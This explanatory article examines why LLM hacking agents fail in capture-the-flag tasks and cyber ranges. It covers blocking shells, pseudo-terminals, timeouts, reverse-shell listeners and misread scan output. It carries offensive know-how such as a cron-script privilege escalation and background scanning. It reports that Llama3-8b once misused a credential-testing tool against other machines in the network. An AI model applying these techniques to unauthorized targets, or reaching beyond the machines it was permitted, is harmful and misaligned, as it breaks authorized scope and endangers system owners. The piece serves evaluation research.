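# How hacking agents fail with interactive tools and unfamiliar environments

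## Agents, shells and the meaning of brittleness

A hacking agent is a language model that issues commands in a loop to find and exploit weaknesses in an application, a computer or a whole network. AI developers and government institutes run these agents against practice targets to estimate how much a model would help an attacker. Security firms might also use them for part of penetration testing, the slow and expensive work of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

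*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates from single digits up to 80 percent, depending largely on how developers build the agent. Some of this variation reflects skill with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its set-up that let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Some of it comes from more ordinary problems. A program the agent started may be waiting for input, a scan may exceed its time limit, or the target may run a different version of the software from the one the agent's method fits. Engineers can fix some of these failures quickly, but others may come from the model itself.

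A shell is a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs; on Linux the usual one is bash. A process is a running program, with its own input and output. A container is an isolated environment for processes, with its own files and network connections. Testers can wreck and rebuild a container in seconds, and Docker is the software commonly used to make them. A service is a process that waits for requests from other machines, such as a web server. A port is a numbered address on a machine where a service receives requests. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability.

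### One turn of the loop

The software around the model that runs its commands, returns their output and manages its memory is the scaffold. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, divide each turn $t$ of the loop into three steps:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's memory, which is the text that the scaffold sends to the model. The model returns a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$. The scaffold runs the action on the environment, whose state changes from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and collects an observation $o_t$. The scaffold then adds the response and observation to the memory for the next turn.

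Suppose the action is `cat file.txt`. The scaffold extracts this command from the response and passes it to bash, in a container running Kali Linux, which comes with security tools. Bash starts a process that prints the file's contents and then ends. The scaffold pastes the printed text into the next prompt, below the model's earlier responses, and the model writes another command or submits an answer. The details vary between scaffolds. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents one tool for shell commands and one for Python scripts, and asks them to give a reason for each call.

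That text is the model's only source of information about the target. In a plain scaffold, the model can't see the screen or tell that time is passing while a command runs, so it depends on the process ending by itself and leaving text it can use. A command that returns nothing to the agent until it ends or reaches a time limit is known as a blocking call, and in the simplest scaffolds every command is one. This is harmless for `cat`, but an interactive program, such as a debugger or a remote shell, keeps running and waits for further input. The Execute step then has no natural end, even if the model chose a sensible program.

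A turn can also go wrong because the agent has lost information from earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues' agent keeps only the initial prompt and the last three turns. A password that appears in turn 2 is gone from the prompt by turn 6 unless the model has copied it into the notes it writes in each response. Bouchari and colleagues' agent keeps the whole history and condenses it when it grows too long, which may remove a detail that matters later.

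Budgets have also grown greatly. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 turns for a task without hints, with an input limit of 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens on a single simulated network. An agent may have failed under the first budget only because it ran out of turns, so scores from different years are hard to compare unless the budgets are known.

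### What the agents attack

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden string, called the flag. Researchers like the format because scoring is easy, since a program only has to check whether the submitted string matches the flag.

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from the practice platform picoCTF, which *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a flag. The agent works in a shell inside a container, because a careless command could do lasting damage to a real machine. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) left out ten of the tasks as faulty.

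Cybench is harder, with 40 tasks from four recent competitions. The first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours and 54 minutes. Some tasks run a server in a separate container that the agent can reach only over the network. An automated probe checks that each server is up, and a solution script confirms that each task is solvable.

The 104 XBOW tasks cover only web applications. According to Waisman's *XBOW validation benchmarks* (2024), the security company XBOW had outside penetration-testing firms write them from scratch so that no model could have read the solutions in training. Each task is a self-contained Docker image, and in Bouchari and colleagues' experiments the agent starts with only the task's web address.

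*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that in CTF tasks of this sort, a single container typically hosts a single service, so the agent has little to search through or ignore. The paper concludes that such tests can show whether an agent has mastered a particular technique, but not whether it can plan a whole attack.

Single vulnerable machines come closer to that. VulnHub and Hack The Box offer complete systems with planted weaknesses, usually running several services each. The agent starts outside, without an account, and has to work its way up to full control. It cannot demonstrate lateral movement there, which is the step from one captured machine to the next.

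Testers need a network for that. The best-known practice network is GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is the Microsoft system companies use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows computers. OWASP's *Game of Active Directory* entry, in a public directory of deliberately vulnerable software, lists five virtual machines in the main lab, divided into three domains (groups of accounts and computers under common management) and two forests (separate collections of domains). An attacker has to chain techniques, using what they get from one machine to break into another.

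A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which testers can test a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones" for a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an agent that stalls halfway still gets a usable score.

Even the largest of these differs from a live system because someone designed it to be solved. Deng and colleagues note that the designer of a CTF task guarantees a way in, whereas a real target may have no exploitable vulnerability.

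### Measuring brittleness

An agent's score on any of these tests depends on its skill, luck, budget and surroundings. To isolate the effect of the surroundings, one must compare the original task with a variant that has the same vulnerability and the same exploit but differs in something else, such as the names in the source code, an extra service on the machine or the layout of a tool's output. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) produces families of variants by rewriting a task's code automatically, and runs the known solution on each to confirm that it still works.

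Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on the original and $q$ its success rate on the variant, with the same model, scaffold and budget. The drop is $p - q$, and the retained share is $q/p$. Brittleness is a large loss of success after a change of this kind, so a brittle agent has a large drop and a small retained share. The definition sets no threshold for "large", so readers should look at both the drop and the retained share.

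Here is an invented example, with 100 runs of each agent on each task.

| Agent (invented) | Original, $p$ | Variant, $q$ | Drop, $p-q$ | Retained share, $q/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50% |
| B | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 90% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% |

Agent A is brittle, while Agent B is not, even though B is much worse at the task. B fails nine times in ten on the original, before anything has changed, so a change of surroundings cannot explain those failures. The most obvious explanation is that B lacks a skill or tool the task requires. Its low $p$ would be the same whether it coped well or badly with change, so only $q$ can be used to tell which is true.

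Agent C shows why the retained share is not enough on its own. It keeps half of its success, just as A does, but the loss is five runs in a hundred. For independent runs the standard error of the drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs on each task. For C this comes to about 3.7 points, which gives a 95 percent range from roughly −2 to 12 points, and "no drop" sits comfortably inside it. For A the range is about 28 to 52. When $p$ is close to zero there is hardly anything to lose, and at zero the retained share has no value at all. Honarvar and colleagues accordingly chose only tasks that models could already solve.

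Even a genuine drop needs careful interpretation. Some variants take more work, even for human experts, because they have more code to read or more services to check. An agent may then run out of budget on the variant while still making progress, as happened in nearly all the failures that Honarvar and colleagues recorded. Measuring $q$ again with a larger budget would show how much of the drop comes from the budget limit. If the solution to a public task was in the model's training data, $p$ is too high, and the drop partly measures the loss of a remembered answer.

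### Two explanations and what they predict

If agent A's 40-point drop is real, one explanation is a tooling gap, a failure that better tools, documentation or interfaces would fix without changing the model. For example, the variant may make a scanner print more text than before, and the scaffold may cut off the output just before the line that matters. The rival explanation is a generalization limit, a failure that persists even with good tools because the model does not apply a method it knows to new conditions. In that case, the model receives the full scanner output but keeps sending requests to the address where such flaws usually are, even though this one is at an unfamiliar address.

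If the tools improve while the model stays the same, $q$ should rise from 40 percent towards 80 if a tooling gap caused the drop. $p$ should hardly change in that case, since the tools already worked well on the original. If a generalization limit caused the drop, $q$ should stay near 40, and better tools might even widen the drop by raising $p$.

Replacing the model while the tools stay fixed should have the opposite effect. With a tooling gap, the new model fails on the variant in the same places as the old one, because no model can read a line the scaffold has discarded. With a generalization limit, $q$ depends on the model, and one that generalizes better should retain more of its success. Bouchari and colleagues found a fairly pure tooling gap. Two quite different agents, neither of which had a browser, failed at web attacks that need one.

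These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. A capable model with access to a shell and Python can write the tool it lacks, so a change of model may close what was a tooling gap. Peng and colleagues saw agents turn to Python in this way after losing specialized tools, though it helped little on hard tasks. Tools can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Deng and colleagues' tool layer, for example, includes ready-made sequences of steps from expert attackers. If $q$ rises after such an addition, the model may have gained better access to the target, or it may have received the method it had failed to carry over. A fair test of the tooling gap would improve what the model can reach and read without giving it the solution.

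Whether a tool is better depends on the model using it. When Zhang and colleagues let agents control a terminal more directly, one model solved more tasks without hints and another solved fewer.

Some failures fit neither explanation neatly. Deng and colleagues sort failures into Type A, which go away with better tools and instructions, and Type B, which persist because the agent plans badly or loses track of what it has found. Type A is close to a tooling gap. Type B differs from a generalization limit, because an agent that finds a password and later forgets it has lost a fact rather than failed to transfer a method. Deng and colleagues hold that Type B failures have much the same root cause across models, yet they reduced these failures by changing the scaffold. If "interfaces" is read broadly enough to include the scaffold, some Type B failures would be tooling gaps after all.

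To separate the explanations, an experiment therefore needs at least two models and two sets of tools, with $p$ and $q$ measured for every combination. If the better tools help only the stronger model, an experiment that changes one factor at a time can miss the effect.

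## Interactive programs and long-running commands

Programs that do not exit on their own are the clearest examples of a tooling gap. A model that can write any debugger command correctly may still be unable to use a debugger, which pauses another program so that it can be inspected. If every command the model runs is a blocking call, the model cannot send input until the debugger exits, but the debugger exits only when it receives `quit`. The debugger waits until a time limit stops it, and the model then gets an error message or an empty result. Database prompts, password prompts and remote shells cause the same deadlock.

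*Evaluating LLMs for Privilege-Escalation Scenarios* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) describes this problem in an early hacking agent called Wintermute. The agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and tries to become root, the account with full control. It sends commands over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, through a library that waits for each command to finish. A successful attack often turns the command into an interactive root shell, which keeps running. The library therefore keeps waiting, and the agent hangs even though it has become root.

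Wintermute sets a time limit on each command. When the limit expires, it captures whatever is on the screen, resets the connection and searches the captured text for signs of root access. If it finds none, it adds the text to the model's history as the result of the command. The time limit also handles slow commands, the text viewer `less` and the editor `vi`, which Wintermute can open but not quit. This simple method was enough for the experiment because each run ended once the agent had root. In a longer attack, the agent would need to take its next step inside the root shell, but the reset closes that shell.

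A captured screen is little help with a password prompt, because the agent still can't type a reply. In later experiments, Happe and colleagues gave the model a separate command, `test_credentials`, that tries an account name and password. It works only on the machine where the agent already has an account. Llama3-8b, a small model, once got the command's name wrong and tried to use it on other machines in the network.

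### Pipes and pseudo-terminals

A Linux process normally starts with one stream for input, one for output and one for error messages. A simple scaffold connects these to pipes, which only carry bytes from one process to another. A terminal also echoes what the user types, has a width and a height, and turns key combinations such as Ctrl-C into signals that interrupt the running program. A pseudo-terminal is a terminal implemented in software. The program holds one end, which behaves like a screen and keyboard, and the scaffold holds the other, where it writes keystrokes and reads the output.

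Programs can check whether their input is a terminal or a pipe, and many behave differently in each case. On a terminal, Python shows a prompt and runs each line as it arrives. On a pipe, it shows no prompt and reads to the end of the input before running anything, so a scaffold that writes one line and waits for an answer will wait indefinitely. The login program `ssh` normally reads passwords from the terminal rather than from its input stream, so it never receives a password sent through a pipe.

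Output can also get stuck in a buffer. Many programs send text to a terminal line by line, but collect it into blocks of several thousand bytes when they write to a pipe. A short question such as "Enter your name" may then stay in the program's memory, where the model can't see it. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used a language model to package 658 CTF tasks in containers, and their prompt requires a wrapper around each program that switches this buffering off. They also warn the model that a task program may exit without printing anything when run directly, because it was designed to get its input from a network service, and that this doesn't mean the program is broken. An agent that attacks such a program may also see no output, but it doesn't get this warning.

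A pseudo-terminal fixes the missing prompt and most of the buffering, but it also adds the agent's own typing and control codes for colours and cursor movements to the output, which the scaffold has to clean up. Some commands also become interactive when they have a terminal. `git log`, which lists a software project's history, prints everything and exits when it writes to a pipe, but on a terminal it usually opens a long list in `less` and waits for a key. A scaffold that switches from pipes to a pseudo-terminal can therefore block on a command that used to work.

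### Guessing whether a program is waiting

A pseudo-terminal lets the scaffold type to a running program, but the scaffold still has to decide when to stop reading and return the output to the model. For ordinary shell commands, the scaffold can type the command and then, on a new line, a second command that prints a random string. When the shell prints the string, the first command must have ended. This method fails with an interactive program such as a debugger, which is still running and receives the second line as input. At best, the debugger rejects the line as an unknown command.

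Without such a marker, the scaffold has to guess whether a program is waiting for input. One rule is to assume it is waiting after ten seconds without output. The scaffold then can't distinguish a password cracker that prints nothing for a minute from a debugger at its prompt. Even when the guess is right, the delay adds up to more than eight minutes over fifty debugger steps. A shorter threshold saves time but makes the scaffold mistake more busy programs for waiting ones.

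Another rule compares the last line of output with a list of known prompts, such as `(gdb)` for a common debugger or `mysql>` for a database client. This is fast, but no list is complete, people change their prompts, and a text file may end in a line that looks like a prompt. A second model can judge the output instead. This handles unfamiliar prompts better, but each judgement requires an extra call.

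Linux can also show whether a local process is waiting to read from its terminal, which is better evidence than a lack of output. This doesn't help with a remote shell, because the local program that holds the connection is always waiting for both keystrokes and network data. It looks the same whether the remote machine is computing or waiting for a password.

A scaffold can avoid most of this guesswork by returning whatever output has appeared after a few seconds, with a note that the program is still running. The model can then wait, type something or interrupt the program. This seems the soundest arrangement, because the model has information about which program it started and roughly what the output should look like. The drawback is that the model wastes a turn whenever the output isn't ready.

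### Lost state, nested shells and misdirected input

*debug-gym* (2025), an environment in which models debug Python code, distinguishes the state of the environment, $s_{\text{env}}$, from the state of a particular tool, $s_{\text{tool}}$. Editing a file changes the environment's state, while removing a breakpoint, a line at which the debugger pauses the program, changes the debugger's state. Because of this difference, a scaffold that starts a new shell for every command keeps files between turns but loses everything held only in a process, including the current directory, variables, breakpoints and open connections.

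A `cd` command, which changes the current directory, has no lasting effect in a scaffold that starts a new shell for each command. The model has to write full paths or put `cd` and the next command on one line. Happe and colleagues noticed that their models never changed directory in any run and list this among the habits that felt unlike a human tester's, but it is the right habit in this kind of scaffold.

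A shell that stays open between calls keeps this state, but the effects of mistakes also persist. If the model omits a closing quotation mark, bash waits for the rest of the quoted text and treats the commands that follow as part of it. The model gets no output or error message, and may conclude that the target has stopped responding when the model only needs to send Ctrl-C.

Nested shells make this worse. Suppose an agent works from a shell in a Kali container, logs in to the target, and starts a MySQL database client there. Everything it types now goes to that client. If the agent forgets this and types `ls` to list files, MySQL shows a continuation prompt instead of an error and waits for the semicolon that ends a database statement. The agent's next commands become part of the same unfinished statement. Leaving is also error-prone, because each `exit` closes one layer and an agent that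 sends one too many logs out of the target.

If an agent types a command at a password prompt by mistake, the command does not appear on the screen. The target treats it as a wrong password, and several wrong passwords can lock the account.

Misdirected input can also produce a false success. If the connection to the target drops, the agent's commands run in its own container, where programs often run as root. `whoami` then prints `root`, and an agent that missed the disconnection may report full control of a machine it is no longer connected to. Checking the hostname would expose the mistake. Happe and colleagues do a similar check for safety when they prepare their test machines, comparing the hostname they see over SSH with the expected one before they plant a vulnerability.

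### A 12-minute scan under a 5-minute limit

A command can also exceed the scaffold's time limit without waiting for input. Suppose a scan of the target takes 12 minutes and the scaffold stops every command after 5. The model starts the scan and receives a message that it timed out. It tries again, but the scan starts over and stops at the same point.

Retrying is sensible when failures are partly a matter of chance. If each attempt finishes within the limit with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

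$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With $f = 0.3$, three attempts succeed about 66 percent of the time. A scan that always takes 12 minutes has $f = 0$, and the formula gives zero for any $k$, so the model needs to change how it runs the scan.

| Minutes | Repeating the scan | Background job with a log file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First attempt starts | Scan starts and the scaffold returns at once |
| 4 | Agent is still waiting | Agent reads the first results in the log |
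| 5 | Limit stops the first attempt, second starts | Scan continues |
| 8 | Agent is still waiting | Agent reads more results |
| 10 | Limit stops the second attempt, third starts | Scan continues |
| 12 | Agent is still waiting | Scan ends and the log is complete |
| 15 | Limit stops the third attempt, no result | Agent is already using the results |

A background job is a command that the shell starts without waiting for it to finish. The model in the right-hand column runs the scan as a background job and sends its output to a file. It then waits four minutes at a time, which keeps each wait under the limit, and reads the file after each wait. This takes four or five turns.

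The waits matter because an agent that checks the log continuously can run out of turns. At five seconds a turn, 12 minutes of checking takes 144 turns. Zhuo and colleagues stop each attempt after 40 turns, which an agent would use up in under three and a half minutes at that pace.

Running a scan in the background can fail, depending on how the scaffold handles processes. A background job inherits the output pipe of the shell that started it, and some scaffolds keep reading until every process has closed that pipe. The call then still blocks unless the model has redirected the job's output to a file. Other scaffolds stop every process a command started as soon as the call returns, which kills the scan within a second. The model may then need to detach the job from the session, which only works if the scaffold leaves detached processes running.

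The model could also divide the work. If the time grows in proportion to the number of ports, three scans that each cover a third of the ports would take about four minutes each and return their results normally. This approach works poorly for a task that can't resume partway through, such as a long calculation with no saved state.

Some agents can set the time limit themselves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), each player acts by sending a short program to the game server through a command-line client. The agent chooses how long the client waits for a result, and the default is one minute. This removes the fixed ceiling, but the agent has to estimate the duration in advance, which it doesn't need to do with the background job. If it starts with a five-minute limit and doubles it after each failure, the 12-minute scan finishes on the third attempt, after 5 + 10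 + 12 = 27 minutes.

### Lost output and leftover processes

When a command reaches its time limit, some scaffolds discard everything it printed and return only the timeout message, even though a scan that has run for five minutes may already have found the one open port that matters. Wintermute handled this better in 2023 because its captured screen keeps the partial output. But a scaffold can't recover text that was still in the program's own buffer when the limit stopped it, so tools that write their results to a file as they run are safer.

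Stopping a local command does not always stop the process it started on another machine. If an agent starts a scan on a captured machine through SSH, the scan may keep running after the local SSH program ends. Three retries can then leave several scans competing for the same network connection, which slows them all. The agent gets back only three timeouts, which it may treat as evidence that the target is blocking it.

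### Listeners and the missing clock

Some attacks need two programs to run at once. In a reverse shell, the target connects back to the attacker's machine and accepts commands over that connection. A program called a listener must already be waiting on the attacker's machine when the exploit runs. This is impossible if the scaffold allows only one command at a time. The agent starts the listener, which blocks until the time limit stops it. When the agent then runs the exploit, the target tries to connect to a port where nothing is listening, so the agent sees a failure even if the exploit is correct.

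Running the listener in the background lets the target connect, and the log file will record the connection, but the agent also has to send commands through it. An ordinary background job has no convenient channel for input, so for a reverse shell the agent needs a session that stays open for both input and output.

Timing causes trouble even when no command blocks, because a model has no clock. Unless the scaffold prints the time, a command that took a tenth of a second and one that took four minutes look alike in the prompt. On one machine in Happe and colleagues' later experiments, a scheduled job ran a script as root every minute, and an ordinary user could edit the script. GPT-4-Turbo found the script and, by round 21, had altered it so that the job would create a root shell. In rounds 22 to 25 it tried to open the shell and failed because the job had not run yet. It spent rounds 26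 to 60 examining other scheduled jobs and never tried again, although the root shell had appeared in the meantime.

GPT-4-Turbo took about 1.5 seconds on average to produce a command in these experiments, so four attempts used about six seconds of model time. The job runs once a minute. If the commands themselves returned immediately, there was roughly a one in ten chance of the job running in that time. The model had done the difficult part but gave up within seconds, whereas the ideal solution that Happe and colleagues describe includes a 60-second wait.

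A human tester instead handled the delay by creating a file that would change when the job ran and watching it with `tail -f`, which prints new lines as they arrive. This command never ends by itself, so it would block in a simple scaffold. The difference between the human and the model may therefore be partly due to their tools. The model's failure to try again later is harder to explain this way, since GPT-4-Turbo could have repeated the attempt in any of 35 further rounds. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and this case is weak evidence of how often current agents make the same mistake.

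### Sessions, screens and special commands

A persistent shell is the simplest remedy for lost state because it keeps the working directory, variables and logins from one call to the next. The agent or scaffold still has to decide when a command has ended, and one stuck program blocks all other commands in that shell. A scaffold with persistent shells should therefore offer more than one, and a way to interrupt or restart each.

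A scaffold can use *tmux*, a program that keeps terminals open when nobody is connected to them, to send keystrokes and read back the visible text. The model then works with roughly what a human would see, so it can use an editor or a full-screen menu. But if the scaffold reads the screen before the program has reacted, the model sees the old screen and may assume its keystroke was lost and send it again. Long output also scrolls out of view unless the scaffold saves it.

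Zhuo and colleagues' agents use commands for particular kinds of program. These commands come from an earlier scaffold called EnIGMA, and the paper's appendix lists them.

| Purpose | Debugger | Network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Open a session | `debug_start` | `connect_start` |
| Act within it | `debug_add_breakpoint`, `debug_continue`, `debug_step`, `debug_exec` | `connect_sendline`, `connect_exec` |
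| Close it | `debug_stop` | `connect_stop` |

To inspect a program, the model calls `debug_start` with the program's path, sets a breakpoint and calls `debug_continue`. The program runs to the breakpoint and pauses. The model can then read memory with `debug_exec`, which passes any command to the debugger, or use `debug_step` to move forward by a chosen number of machine instructions. Each call returns quickly and the debugger stays open between calls, so the model can work out an input in Python and then come back to the same breakpoint.

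The command names also determine where input goes, so a line sent with `connect_sendline` goes to the network connection and cannot reach the debugger. Input can still reach the wrong program within the connection. If the remote shell has started a database client, the line goes to that client. There is also no command just for reading output. Output that arrives late may have to wait for the model's next action, unless the model can fetch it with `connect_exec`, which passes other commands to the connection program.

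These commands cover only the programs they were designed for, so a text editor or a graphical tool would need its own set. The documentation refers to "the current" session for both debuggers and connections, which suggests that the agent can have only one of each open at a time. That is enough for most CTF tasks but probably too few for an attack on a network, where the agent may need shells on several machines.

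Zhuo and colleagues offer the commands but say there is no guarantee that models will use them regularly. Weak models may also fail to format commands correctly. Happe and colleagues examined 720 rounds by Llama3-8b, which had only two commands available, and found that 30 percent contained a correctly formed command. The model kept inventing others, such as `exec_cat`. A simple correction in the scaffold raised the usable share to 62 percent, but the model still solved none of the test machines without hints.

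A strong model can often avoid an interactive session by writing a script that opens the connection, sends the first line, reads the answer, calculates a reply and exits. The scaffold can run this script like any ordinary command. Debuggers, too, can usually run a prepared list of commands and quit. But the model has to predict how the exchange will go, and each correction to the script means restarting the exchange from the beginning. Restarting is harmless on a practice server that accepts any number of connections, but the model may get only one attempt if a service crashes after a failed exploit or blocks an account after three wrong passwords.

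### What the measurements show

There appears to be no published ablation experiment that removes only the interactive tools from a hacking agent built on a current model. The nearest evidence in security is Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Cybench, in which direct control of a terminal helped one model and hurt another. The comparison used models from 2024, so it is a poor guide to agents in 2026.

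Newer models have been tested on general terminal benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in fields that include system administration and security. Each task has an instruction, a container, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark's own agent, Terminus 2, sends tmux keystrokes to a persistent terminal. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 with this agent solved 21 of 36 development tasks, or 58 percent. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent range of about 42 to 74 percent. There was no version without the persistent terminal, so the terminal's contribution to the score is unknown.

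*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built its tasks from developers' recordings of their own terminal sessions. Eight frontier models attempted 200 manually checked tasks, and the best solved 62.5 percent. In failed runs, the models often used extra computation exploring the environment without making progress. Across six agent frameworks, the choice of framework mainly affected the cost of solving tasks and had little effect on how many an agent could solve. This is evidence against the idea that better interfaces would remove most failures.

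The tasks limit how far that finding carries over to interactive programs. Chu and colleagues discarded recordings that used full-screen programs such as `vim` and `nano`. They also required each task to have a reference script that runs to the end without an error. Every task can therefore be solved without live interaction, and this procedure tends to leave out the tasks where the interface would matter most. Scores on the new benchmark correlate only weakly with scores on Terminal-Bench ($r = 0.20$), so a good result on one terminal benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another.

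*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) is a proper ablation of debugger use with current models, though it concerns ordinary Python programs. Agents try to locate a fault under three conditions. In the first, they have only the problem description and the source code. In the second, they can also run the program and step through it in a debugger. The third adds a two-sentence instruction to gather evidence from the running program before deciding. Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 each attempt every case twice under each condition, with a limit of 50 rounds of tool use.

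If a debugger makes no difference in the second condition, the agents may not have needed it or may not have opened it, and the third condition's explicit instruction helps to separate the two. This control is just as relevant to hacking agents, given Zhuo and colleagues' warning about unused commands. The paper's subtitle describes these models as "at the Accuracy Ceiling", which would limit what the comparison can reveal, because a debugger can hardly improve the results of a model that already finds nearly every fault by reading the source code.

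Hacking agents often have less to read, because many CTF tasks provide a compiled program without its source, and a remote target may provide only a network address. A debugger or a live connection could matter more in these cases, but a capable model may replace either with a script. An informative ablation would therefore need tasks where a script is a poor substitute, such as querying a server that accepts only one connection and changes its questions depending on the answers.

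## Unexpected and misleading tool output

Even when a command finishes on time, the model may misread its output. The output may also be ambiguous, or the scaffold may garble or cut it before the model sees it. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists misread scan output as a cause in 40 of 195 failed penetration-testing trials with three early models.

### One scan and its readings

The port scanner `nmap` sends requests to a range of ports and lists how each one responds. Here is an invented example of its output.

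```
Host is up (0.0021s latency).
Not shown: 997 closed tcp ports (reset)
PORT      STATE     SERVICE
22/tcp    open      ssh
80/tcp    filtered  http
8080/tcp  open      http-proxy
```

| Part of the output | Correct reading | Incorrect reading |
|---|---|---|
| 997 closed ports and three listed | `nmap` tried 1,000 ports, its default number. The other 64,535 are unknown. | The target has no other services. |
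| Port 80, filtered | No usable reply came back, perhaps because of a firewall. There may or may not be a web server. | A web server is running on port 80. |
| Port 8080, http-proxy | Something accepts connections. In a basic scan, `nmap` fills in the usual name for the port number without checking it. | The target runs proxy software. |

An agent that makes the last mistake may use its budget pursuing flaws in proxy software when an ordinary web application is running on port 8080.

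Language models could already handle short port scans in 2023. In *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie*, Moskal, Laney and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to summarize one, and it correctly named the service on the open port and its version. It added that no other open ports were detected, which was true of the 1,000 ports scanned. But an agent that later works only from the summary can't tell that most ports are untested.

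### Control codes, cuts and noise

Tools that print in colour insert control codes around the coloured words. A terminal hides these codes, but in a prompt they appear as fragments such as `[31m`, sometimes in the middle of a phrase that the scaffold is searching for. Progress bars also clutter the prompt, because the program redraws one line hundreds of times and a scaffold that saves the raw text may paste in every version.

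Scaffolds also cut long output, which may remove the line the agent needs. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2024) tested this in *HackSynth* with an agent that keeps only the first part of each output. With two small models, the agent solved more picoCTF tasks as the limit rose to 250 characters, or about three lines, and fewer beyond that as more irrelevant text got through. In a second set of tasks, nearly every command's output began with standard connection text that used up much of the limit, so Muzsai and colleagues doubled it to 500 characters.

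Other scaffolds allow far more output. The coding scaffold SWE-agent has a default limit of 100,000 characters, and *TurnCost* (2026) found cuts in only 518 of 56,164 outputs, or 0.9 percent. However, 367 of the 600 runs had at least one cut. When the scaffold added advice on how to narrow the query, as it did after 468 cuts, the agent's next action narrowed it 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.0 percent after the 50 cuts without advice. The scaffold did not assign the advice at random, so some of this gap may come from differences in the outputs. But the advice takes only a sentence, so there is little reason to leave it out.

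A higher limit also lets more irrelevant output into the prompt. Deng and colleagues tested the effect by padding 50 instructions with real output from penetration-testing tools. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed more than 90 percent of the instructions correctly when the prompt filled up to 40 percent of the context window. Their success rate fell to 78 percent when the window was 60 percent full and 61 percent when it was 80 percent full. Of the failures beyond 40 percent, 42 percent involved overlooking information in the prompt and 31 percent involved inventing tool output. All three models date from 2024, so the thresholds may differ for current models.

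### Errors that look like results

Some web servers respond to requests for missing pages with an error page but a success status code. An agent that guesses addresses and checks only the status code will conclude that every page it tries exists. It can detect this by requesting a random address that almost certainly doesn't exist and comparing the response with those to its guesses.

A tool may also print a normal-looking summary after an error. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen et al., 2025) reports that an automated version of the agent PentestGPT left placeholders such as `[target IP]` in its `nmap` commands in over half of its attempts. When `nmap` can't find an address for its target, it prints an error but still finishes with its usual closing line, which lists zero hosts up. If the scaffold or a summary keeps only that line, the agent may conclude that the target is offline.

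An empty reply is even harder to interpret. A closed port normally refuses a connection at once, while silence more often points to a firewall. But the tool may also have crashed and written its message to an error stream that the scaffold ignores, or it may have saved its results in a file. Exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they end, help distinguish some of these cases. For example, the search program `grep` prints nothing when it finds no match, but its exit code is 1 for no match and 2 for an error. A scaffold can show the exit code and both the output and error streams using only a few extra tokens.

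An agent can learn little from exit codes when a target returns nothing, so it needs a different test. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) suggests requesting only a page's headers to check whether the server is up, instead of repeating the request that failed.

Moskal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 ten times on a target with no open ports. It sensibly continued to scan every time, using five different commands. But when the target's only open service was a mail server without a vulnerability, the model proposed the same irrelevant exploit in all ten runs.

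### Cleaning and compression

The simplest remedy is to remove control codes before the text reaches the model. Mai and colleagues' agent, TermiAgent, does this first. Removing them loses a little information, because colour sometimes carries meaning. The tool linPEAS, which looks for ways to gain root on Linux, uses colour to mark the most promising findings, and without it those lines look much like the others. A more careful cleaner would replace the colour with a word.

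TermiAgent then produces two shorter versions of the cleaned text. The module that writes the next command gets a list of commands and their outcomes, while the module that plans the stages of the attack gets only a summary of its progress. TermiAgent also considers why it ran each command when shortening the text, so it can keep version numbers from a scan and the outcome of an exploit attempt.

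This saves space, but it favours what the agent was already looking for, so it is likely to drop unexpected details. Removing TermiAgent's memory selection greatly reduced its success, but Mai and colleagues did not test the compression separately from the choice of which memories to show.

### Summaries by a second model

Several agents use a second model call to summarize each output. *AutoAttacker* (2024) instructs the model to keep a running history in brief sentences and abbreviations. Moskal and colleagues were more worried about losing details, so they instruct the model to keep every address, open port and version number from a scan. They also have it begin the summary with SUCCESS or FAIL. This label makes the next decision easier, but the model has to choose one even when the output is ambiguous. If it labels an empty reply FAIL, the agent may abandon a service that was only slow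 to answer.

Compressing tool output is particularly risky for exact values. According to *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), prose and code in tool output tolerate heavy compression, but one changed character in a path or identifier can make a later action fail. The same applies to passwords and hashes.

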